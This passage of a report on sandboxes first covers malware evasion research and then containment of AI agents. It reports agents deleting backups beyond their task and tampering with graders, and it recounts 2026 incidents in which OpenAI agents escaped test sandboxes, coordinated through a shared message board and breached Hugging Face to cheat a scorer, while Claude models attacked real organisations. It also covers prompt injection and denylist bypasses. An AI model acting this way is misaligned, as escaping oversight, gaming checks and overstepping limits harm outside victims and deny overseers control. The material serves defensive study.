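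When Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to VirusTotal and other services, 32 sandboxes ran it, for between 30 seconds and four minutes each. Only four skipped the program's pauses, which suggests that few companies use this technique. Skipping doesn't work on every form of waiting, because a program can pass the time with a long calculation instead.

### Real hardware and comparisons

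If malware hides its behaviour because it recognises a virtual machine, the analyst can run it on a physical computer. Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) used this method in *BareCloud* to find evasive samples automatically. They ran each sample at the same time in four environments: a common virtual machine, an emulator, a hypervisor-based system designed to be hard to detect, and a physical computer without monitoring software. They compared the physical computer's disk before and after the run and recorded its network traffic from outside. A sample that changed the physical computer but left the others untouched had probably recognised them.

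Two runs can also differ for innocent reasons. A program may choose a random file name, or a server may give a different reply a minute later. The researchers therefore gave all four environments the same basic software and the same answers to address lookups. They also compared the runs in stages, first checking whether both had changed any files, then which files and how, so a random file name lowered the similarity score but did not reduce it to zero.

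The researchers used 111 samples known to be evasive and 119 known not to be to decide how large a difference should count as evasion. They chose a strict cut-off that raised no false alarms but caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. Applied to 110,005 samples from 2013, it flagged 5,835, or 5.3%. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computer but in none of the other three environments. Even the system designed to be hard to detect recorded no lasting changes from 78% of the flagged samples.

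The 5.3% doesn't measure how common evasion was, because the strict cut-off probably missed many evasive samples, while the researchers had deliberately included samples that did little in the emulator. Some of the flagged samples may have been false alarms. By the 3/n rule, finding no false alarms among 119 samples is still compatible with a rate of about 2.5%. In a collection of this size, that rate would produce some 2,600 false alarms, nearly half of the samples flagged.

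A smaller test gives more direct evidence that real hardware helps. In 2011 Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel tested 42 malware samples from seven families, all known to hide their malicious behaviour in virtual or emulated environments. All 42 showed it on a physical computer. The system they used, BareBox, could restore the computer in four seconds, removing much of the usual delay. However, sophisticated malware could detect the setup that made this possible.

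BareCloud had no monitoring software on the physical computer, so it couldn't identify which processes a sample started or skip the sample's pauses. Comparing four environments takes four machines for every sample, and it works only if the sample acts in at least one. The Michelangelo virus did its damage only on 6 March, so runs on any other day would have missed that damage in all four environments.

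### A computer that looks used

Even a sandbox on a physical computer can look like a laboratory machine, because it returns to a clean snapshot after every run and never builds up the traces that months of ordinary use leave behind. In *Spotless Sandboxes*, Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could recognise sandboxes by this lack of traces. They collected measurements from 270 real users' computers and from sandboxes run by 16 vendors. They trained a simple classifier on half of the sandbox data and tested it on the other half. It distinguished sandboxes from users' computers with 92.86% accuracy.

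This figure measures how easy the sandboxes were to recognise in 2017. It doesn't measure how much malware tried to recognise them. It may understate the problem, because the researchers avoided nearly all personal data, and malware would have no reason to do the same. They also note that checks for virtual machines had become less common. Many companies now run their real work on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them misses valuable victims. Checking for signs of use doesn't have that drawback.

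The remedy, as Alrawi and colleagues recommend, is to make the sandbox look like a computer that someone has been using. Adding a few files may not be enough, because many signs of use accumulate as a computer ages and have to be consistent with one another. Miramirkhani and colleagues developed statistical models of this ageing to help operators choose realistic values. Someone still has to build such a machine and repeat part of the work whenever a new snapshot replaces the old one. An internal sandbox that resembles the company's own computers may also pass the checks of malware that looks for that company in particular.

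### Forcing a program down other paths

Trying many environments is inefficient when most of the differences between them don't affect the program. Moser and colleagues developed a system that changes only the information the program actually uses to make a decision. Suppose a program deletes files on 6 March and the analyst runs it on 14 October:

1. The program asks for the date. The system labels the answer and keeps track of every copy the program makes of it.
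2. The program checks whether the month is March. The system saves a snapshot and lets it continue. Since the month is October, the program prepares to close.
3. The system returns to the snapshot, changes the month to March in every copy, and lets the program continue.
4. The program checks whether the day is the 6th. The system saves another snapshot, and the program again prepares to close.
5. The system returns to the second snapshot and changes the day to the 6th. The program starts deleting files, and the system reports the date that triggers this.

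Two changes replace a search through 365 dates, and the analyst doesn't have to suspect a date beforehand. The system has to change every copy of the date because a program holding two different dates might do something it could never do in reality. The same method works for other information, such as whether a file exists or the computer is online. In real malware, Moser and colleagues found date checks that determined whether destructive code ran, and extracted a bot's commands along with the action each one triggered.

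The number of paths can grow very quickly. A program that makes 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible paths, and following them all would take 12 days at one second each. Küchler and colleagues consider the overhead of such methods too high for services that analyse malware in bulk. Forced exploration is therefore better suited to a single important sample. It can also miss some paths because the system may be unable to find a value that satisfies the program's check. And if the harmful code is still on the attacker's server, no change to the program's inputs will reveal it.

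### What a clean run is worth

A clean run should lower the estimated chance that a program is harmful. The firm with the old records put this chance at 30% for its conversion program. Suppose it runs the program in a sandbox and sees nothing harmful. If 20% of harmful programs show no harmful behavior in that sandbox, and harmless programs never look harmful (both invented figures), the chance falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule.

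Out of 1,000 such programs, 300 are harmful, and 60 of those run cleanly in the sandbox. All 700 harmless programs also run cleanly, so 60 of the 760 clean runs involve a harmful program. A clean run therefore lowers the chance that the firm's program is harmful from 30% to 7.9%. That chance would fall to 2.1% if only 5% of harmful programs ran cleanly, and to 17.6% if half did.

Repeating the same run may add little, because a program that stayed quiet after recognising the sandbox will probably recognise it again. If instead each harmful program had an independent 20% chance of staying quiet in each run, a second clean result would lower the chance that the program is harmful from 7.9% to 1.7%. A run on different hardware or with a later date is more informative than an identical one. If it exposed half of the 60 harmful programs that stayed quiet the first time, a clean result would lower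 the chance from 7.9% to 4.1%.

The log may also show that the program looked for signs of analysis. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) cites research showing that legitimate software also uses evasive techniques, but less often. Suppose the firm saw such a check in 60% of the quiet harmful programs and 2% of the harmless ones. That would be 36 harmful programs and 14 harmless ones, so a program seen making the check would have a 72% chance of being harmful, much higher than before the run. An analyst should therefore record a visible attempt at evasion as a finding, even if nothing else happened.

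Even a 7.9% chance of harm is too high for the firm to relax its precautions. With the weak sandbox from the earlier example, the expected cost would still be about 19,800, against a gain of 2,000. The firm could do without a sandbox only if the chance of harm were no more than one in 2,500. For one clean run to lower the chance that far from 30%, fewer than one in 1,000 harmful programs could go undetected in the run, and no measurement of evasion comes close to supporting a rate that low. The firm should keep the program in the strong sandbox when it converts the real records.

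## Sandboxes for AI agents

The firm with the old records can learn something from a clean test run because it will run the same program again. If it asks an AI agent to convert the records instead, it has no fixed program to test. The agent reads a few records, writes a short program, runs it, looks at the result and writes another. It may write different code for a different batch of records, so a clean run on one batch is weak evidence that a run on another will be clean.

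An AI agent can take instructions from text it comes across while working, so a sentence in a database record could change what it does. It is often given valuable access, such as a login for a company's database, because it would be much less useful without it. When a sandbox refuses a request, an ordinary program usually stops with an error, but an agent can read the error and try another way. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

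### The user, the model and the attacker

Anthropic groups the harm an agent can do by its source. The user may ask for something harmful, out of malice or because they don't understand a command. The model may take a harmful step that nobody asked for. Or an outsider may attack the agent through the files, tools and networks it uses.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for software developers, gives everyday examples of how an agent can put credentials at risk. In one, a user asks an agent to set up a GitHub login, and the agent, without being asked, reads a file of saved passwords "to save you a step". In another, an outsider sends in a security report that asks for the contents of a cloud credentials file "for context", and an unprotected agent supplies them.

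Harm can come from the model, the user or an attacker, and each source calls for different safeguards. Better training may stop the model from opening the password file, but it won't stop a user who insists on it. A filter for an attacker's instructions will miss the model's own mistakes. Limits on the environment work against all three. If the cloud credentials are not in the sandbox, the agent can't send them to anyone.

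Training and filters lower h, the chance of harmful behaviour in the earlier formula, while limits on the environment lower the possible loss. Anthropic believes that h has fallen steadily but that the possible loss keeps growing as companies give agents more access. It also warns that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

### Prompt injection

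A language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the replies from its tools as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but nothing enforces the labels the way a processor keeps a guest out of the host's memory. This lack of enforced separation makes prompt injection possible. In a survey of 39 papers on the security of AI coding agents and related systems, Rashidi lists it as one of four root causes of the problems the papers describe.

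The attacker's text can be in a document, a web page or the description of a tool. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that offer tools to agents, 5.5% of which showed signs of attacks through tool descriptions. A legitimate tool for reading GitHub projects will also deliver a project file that contains hidden instructions, so checking the tool is not enough. A tool on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it.

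Models have become much better at resisting such text. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who sent this kind of text to 10,000 agents would get about ten to follow it.

The results are far worse when the attacker's instructions arrive through the user. In the phishing exercise described earlier, an employee ran a ready-made prompt from an email, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud login in 24 of 25 runs. That 96% rate is for a single prompt, and only after someone had deceived the employee into running it.

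Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Asking the employee for permission probably wouldn't have helped much either, since they had just chosen to run the prompt. The remaining option is to limit file access and network traffic, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Why approval prompts are weak protection

When Anthropic released Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, take this as a sign that people approve almost anything without thinking. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 95% of requests if 95% were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be a better measure, but Anthropic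 doesn't report it. Anthropic did observe *approval fatigue* within weeks of the release, meaning that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

Even an attentive user sees only one step at a time. Reading a settings file and contacting a website may each look reasonable, but together they can be used to steal data.

Anthropic then added a sandbox, built with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, in which the agent can work largely without asking for permission. Permission prompts fell by 84%, and those that remain mostly concern actions outside the sandbox, which are the ones worth reading. Anthropic gives no figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented.

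Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This is a sensible way to supervise one agent whose commands the user understands. It becomes harder when the commands get longer or several agents work at once.

A second AI model can also review an agent's commands. Claude Code's auto mode does this, blocking about 0.4% of harmless commands and missing about 17% of actions that go beyond the task. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, of which 100 went too far, the reviewer would stop 83 of those, miss 17 and block about 40 harmless ones. Unlike a human reviewer, the model doesn't get tired, but it misses enough to justify a sandbox around the agent as well.

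### Lists of forbidden commands

Many agents also have a *denylist*, a list of commands that they must never run. Chen and Lin found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists were fragile, depending on the type of file operation that a list tries to block, such as reading, copying or deleting. Rashidi repeats these figures but reports that they vary with the class of bypass.

Chen and Lin collected lists of blocked commands from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or an open-source agent called OpenCode. They used the blocked commands to infer what each list was meant to prevent. They then used a language model to search the documentation of the other commands on a standard Linux system for ones that could do what the blocked commands did. They ran each candidate in a sandbox to check. To test whether a command could read a file, they put a random code in the file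 and looked for it in the command's output. A list counted as fragile if an unlisted command passed the test.

One list blocked six common ways of displaying a file of secret settings but not the standard tools for copying and comparing files, which can also display it. Professional developers make such omissions too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that must always go to the reviewer, and Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a common text-processing tool that can start other programs.

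The gaps probably exist because people don't know the less common commands and because they leave out commands that also have harmless uses they need. To block reading completely, the average list would need another 217 commands, and the next software installation might add more.

A gap in a denylist doesn't always lead to harm, because a command that isn't on the list generally goes to the user or an automatic reviewer, who may refuse it. Some people who wrote denylists may have wanted only to prevent accidents, in which case blocking the usual delete command is reasonable. But the test could find only the gaps that the language model suggested, so the true rates may be higher. The test also left out network commands.

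If a file boundary keeps the secret file out of the sandbox, it doesn't matter which of the 217 commands the agent tries.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can follow every rule it has and still do more than the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that contains some temporary files and an old-looking backup with the only copy of a company's database password. A careful agent deletes the temporary files and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products shown in the paper also deleted the backup.

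Rashidi's survey reports that AI agents did things they were not allowed to do in up to 17.1% of tasks. The figure comes from a small experiment with 76 tasks, each given with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, never overstepped when the statement was included, but did so in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%) when it was left out.

The rate can exceed 17.1%. With another model, it was 21.1% without the statement. On the full 500-task benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time in Claude Code but only 1.1% of the time in OpenHands, an agent program that pauses to ask before continuing. The software around a model can therefore affect the rate more than the choice of model does.

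These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in daily work, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt them and switched off the permission checks. When a person re-examined 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring were acceptable, all in one type of task. Stating the limits also helped much less in the larger, more varied set, where leaving them out raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models, but it also searched for situations that provoke overstepping.

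Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the company Replit that destroyed over 1,200 records in 2025, and one in the code editor Cursor that erased the main database of a company called PocketOS and its backup in 2026. Telling an agent the limits of its task takes almost no effort and sometimes helps, but only a backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have protected PocketOS's data.

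### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products: the chat service claude.ai, Claude Code and the office agent Cowork.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | A sandbox on the developer's machine | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What it can reach | Files in the current session | Files on the machine, but it can change only the project folder; no network by default | The folder the user chose and a short list of addresses |
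| Who must judge its actions | Nobody | The developer | Nobody, once the user has chosen the folder |
| What Anthropic says it missed | Nothing listed | Project settings that ran too early; attacks that arrive through the user | A leak through a permitted address; security software that could not see inside |

When a claude.ai user asks for a chart, Claude writes a program and runs it in a temporary gVisor container. The program can't access the user's computer, so the user doesn't have to approve anything. The main remaining problem is to protect the servers and keep customers apart, as any cloud provider must. The drawbacks are that Claude can't work on the user's own folders and that its workspace lasts only for the session. Anthropic doesn't list any risk that it missed in this design, but PromptArmor says the design shared the weakness behind the Cowork leak.

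Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and has to work with their real files and tools. Its sandbox lets Claude Code read files but limits changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default. A process outside the sandbox determines whether each command is sandboxed. This makes exceptions easy, but a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can also cause a command to run without the sandbox. Anthropic accepts this risk because most users are developers who can read the commands.

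The developer's judgement cannot help if harmful code runs before Claude Code asks for approval, as happened with the project settings described earlier. Even a developer who opened a stranger's project just to review a change was at risk. Rashidi lists two published flaws of this type. One, in versions before 1.0.111, could run a project's code before asking the developer. The other, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic now advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

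Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, added a category for coding agents in 2026, and contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that worked only when the agent's permission checks were turned off.

Cowork uses a local virtual machine with a fixed boundary, because its users are mostly office workers and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge shell commands. The only host files in the virtual machine are those in the folder the user chooses and in a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception.

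In that version, Cowork could not respond at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors, the small programs that link the agent to other software, because some of them have to work with programs on the host. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent writes. But the connectors now run like any other program on the user's computer, so the virtual machine no longer contains everything the agent can do.

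Besides the leak through a permitted address, corporate customers found that the security software they use to watch each computer for attacks could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but doesn't replace live monitoring. Because the isolation that contains a hostile program also blocks the company's security software, a buyer should ask about logs before installing such a product.

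### Practice at OpenAI, and with Docker and Kubernetes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's machine has no network access and can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders. It has to ask before exceeding these limits. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and the agent's own settings. This makes it harder for an agent to leave behind something that later runs with more access.

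During set-up, the cloud version has network access and any passwords it needs to download software. The service removes these passwords before the agent starts work, so an attacker whose text reaches the agent after that can't use it to steal them. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use its AI agent, Codex. Administrators set rules that employees can't override. Codex may contact expected addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and a second AI agent handles many of the approvals. Login credentials are kept in the computer's password store. Some common commands, such as viewing a proposed change on GitHub, may run outside the sandbox without approval. The logs record what the user asked for, which actions were approved and what the network rules blocked, so security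 staff can see why a command ran.

Developers often run an agent in a Docker container, and OpenAI provides an example with a firewall that permits only listed addresses. OpenAI suggests keeping Codex's own sandbox on inside the container if the container allows it. If the user turns it off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects. In a table of isolation methods, Anthropic rates Docker's strength as "setup dependent" and that of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if correctly set up, though they are slower.

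Companies that run thousands of agents often use Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* gives developers a standard way to create a sandbox, run a command in it and delete it. The operator chooses the isolation technology, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. A company can therefore switch to stronger isolation without rewriting its agents. It still has to decide which network addresses each agent can reach and which passwords it gets.

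### Official guidance and scoring schemes

Government bodies have begun to issue guidance on agents. Anthropic cites advice on adopting agentic AI from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including the US agency CISA and its British counterpart. It also cites a project on the identity and authorisation of agents at NIST, the US standards institute. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models.

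Such documents can help a company decide what to worry about, but a buyer also needs to compare particular sandboxes. In the TechRadar opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder, which sells development environments, looked for a standard for doing this. He found that NIST's risk framework deals with how organisations manage risk, and that OWASP's documents on agents work as checklists but don't produce a score that buyers could compare.

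The closest match was the *agent sandbox taxonomy*, a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running program, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

- **0:** nothing enforces the limit.
- **1:** the program inside can ignore it.
- **2:** software enforces it, and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
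- **3:** the kernel enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it applies.
- **4:** the protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all.

The scheme then applies rules to the scores, such as counting data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. If a company combines several products, the scheme uses the highest score for each layer.

This is better than asking whether an agent is "sandboxed", because it reveals a missing layer, as when a product isolates the program very well but does nothing about credentials. But the strength scale measures how hard a limit is to remove, not how much it permits. Cowork at its release would probably have passed the rule on data theft, because only the chosen folder was visible, a proxy enforced the list of addresses, and the user's credentials stayed outside. PromptArmor still got a confidential file out through a permitted address.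 The taxonomy also scores how finely each limit can be set, which might have revealed the weakness, but the rule doesn't seem to require that score.

Taking the highest score can mislead too. If one product confines the agent's code and another runs its connectors on the host, the first product's strong boundary doesn't contain the connectors. The scores also rate a design without accounting for its flaws, so a microVM earns a 4 even if its software is out of date.

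The project has scored 26 products, almost all from their documentation rather than tests, although it offers a program for checking the claims. The TechRadar article notes two other gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen passwords, and the logging score doesn't reflect how quickly a warning reaches a person. When its author tried to score the sandbox in OpenAI's July incident, the company had published too little to score most of the layers.

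### How much to restrict an agent

An agent with no access to files, a network or tools is safe but nearly useless. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unlimited access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers proposed having the agent make its changes in a separate layer, so that the user can review them before they become permanent. Another system in Rashidi's survey can save and restore an agent's state within a few milliseconds, which makes it quick to undo a step.

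Once a password has left the machine, a sandbox cannot get it back, so it makes sense to give the agent wide freedom to change a copy of the data but strictly limit its outgoing traffic.

An agent can be more cautious without completing fewer tasks. In tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands overstepped far less often than Claude Code but completed 74.8% of tasks across three models, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The researchers probably left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which would slightly inflate its completion rate. Still, the results suggest that most of Claude Code's extra actions were unnecessary.

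How much access an agent needs depends on the job. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three ready-made levels for Codex: reading only, writing in the workspace, and full access. For theft through prompt injection, an attacker needs three things at once: text that the agent will read, private data within its reach, and a way to send the data out. The firm can often remove one of them:

- To convert the old records, the agent needs private data and may meet hostile text in it, so it should work offline on a copy.
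- To research suppliers on the web, it needs the network and will read strangers' text, so it should have no private files or passwords.
- To email invoices, it needs customer data and a way to send it. It should read only text that the firm wrote, and a program outside the sandbox should check each recipient against the customer list.

If a job needs all three, a person should approve each outgoing message, since there would be few enough to read properly. This division doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, so the firm still needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

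There is little direct evidence about which restrictions work best. Rashidi found that none of the surveyed papers compared isolation with fine-grained permissions on the same attacks. Most tested their defences only against attacks the researchers had invented. The case for limiting file and network access first therefore rests mainly on how the known failures happened, including the phishing exercise and the Cowork leak.

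### Keeping an agent away from its grader

AI companies measure coding agents by giving them tasks and running tests on the results. The grader usually has to run the agent's code, which may change the tests or report a false success. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that, without being told to, altered the scoring program or read answers it had already calculated. BenchJack, a program that audits benchmarks, reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular ones without solving the tasks.

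Putting the tests in a new container doesn't fully solve this, because the agent's code still runs next to them. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, which separates running the code from judging it. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that it can pick every second letter of a word, turning "abcdef" into "ace":

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies out the files it changed.
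2. SplitBench adds those files to a clean copy of the project, in a fresh environment with no network.
3. A small program there runs the agent's code on "abcdef" and reports the output, without knowing what it should be.
4. A trusted program outside, called the *Oracle*, holds the expected answer "ace" and compares the two.

If the agent's code takes over the environment in step 3, it can report any result, including a pass. But the Oracle accepts only the right answer, which the code doesn't have. Each group of tests runs in a new environment, so the code can't leave anything behind for the next group.

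The researchers used AI agents to convert tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. They succeeded with 180 of 202. Many of the others needed a running service or set a speed target, neither of which SplitBench supports. The new and original graders agreed on 98.7% of attempts, so the change hardly affects honest results.

During the conversion, agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers had admitted a converted task only if it rejected all its attacks. In a separate, more informative test, agents that could read all the grading code but not the answers tried to pass the finished tasks by cheating. SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests accepted work that didn't solve the task. None succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself.

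Separation can't fix a weak test or hide solutions that are already published. It also works only if the containers hold, which is a big assumption when the agent under test is good at hacking. The principle is also useful outside benchmarks. When the firm's agent reports that it has converted all 10,000 records correctly, the firm should count and compare them using a program that the agent didn't write and can't change.

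## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Keeping a test's answers outside the agent's environment, as SplitBench does, prevents cheating only if the agent can't leave. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old test records and found more cases, most of which they had missed at the time.

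### OpenAI's test and its weak points

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must attack a flawed program and capture a secret string called a *flag*. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, much of the activity came from an experimental model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, was also involved.

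Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial package service that it ran on its own servers. The arrangement had three weaknesses:

- **The package service could contact the internet.** This made it a possible way out, as with any package mirror.
- **Many agents shared one login.** It let them store files as well as download them, so an agent could leave notes for agents in other runs.
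- **Some tasks were probably impossible.** No model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

### Warnings from May to July

An agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April. Clearer signs followed:

- **8 May.** During training, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed.
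- **12 May.** Another agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file, and over the following weeks such notes grew into a message board.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet through the package service. Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June.** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service.
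- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange notes and reach other machines. They advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **4 July.** The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, staff found that agents had taken it over.

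OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service went online, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Despite OpenAI's changes, the agents could still contact a service that had internet access. The company also says that the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand what the notes meant.

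### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then escaped by exploiting the package service.

The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents used such logins and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for internal systems. They also copied some private data into public datasets. The agents affected other outsiders too, including a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose program they took over and used to relay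 their traffic.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents were trying to achieve. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed over a thousand transcripts. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

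Within hours, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Some agents with little chance of passing crashed their own runs to gather information for the rest. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked.

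OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. However, that explanation relies on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

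The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing still joined it.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI itself. These agents had used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over its host, and they read 956 stored secrets, including keys for security tools. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, the staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved and so discovered OpenAI's part in that attack. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins.

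### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into the library's storage location, copied the library and received a reward. OpenAI's review of old training runs found that this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common as training went on. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explaining that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes the next attempt more likely.

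Every gap in a training sandbox could therefore affect the model's behaviour, because the model could learn from it to look for more gaps.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and then removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It required every run in those sandboxes to use a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the experimental model. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

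The longer-term plan has four parts:

- **Containment.** Risky code runs in virtual machines. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding network each limit its traffic, so one failure should not open a way out. High-risk runs may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web content.
- **Monitoring.** An automated system examines the agents' reasoning and actions. It should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious.
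- **Training.** OpenAI is adding checks that discourage cheating and unauthorised access, and setting thresholds for when to intervene in a training run.
- **Incident response.** The company is defining who may pause a run, isolate a system or notify outsiders.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and an alert would not necessarily have helped. The people who received the alert of 27 June understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

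The company also tested the models with the instructions and software that surround them in its products. In preliminary experiments, this reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent was enough to find the logins and share them.

### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

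The tests used an environment run by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The models used this connection, so this was not an escape. They got into the organisations' systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords, which took no advanced hacking.

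The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Harm | Sign that the target was real | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | It eventually recognised the systems as real | Continued in all four runs, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise |
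| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | It noted that on the real internet this would be an attack | Decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The target's cloud account had no connection to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

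One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Like any sandbox for hostile code, a scanner should hold only decoy credentials.

The newest model behaved best, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against concluding much from the three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison. The scenarios differed, and the internal model may have seen a clearer sign.

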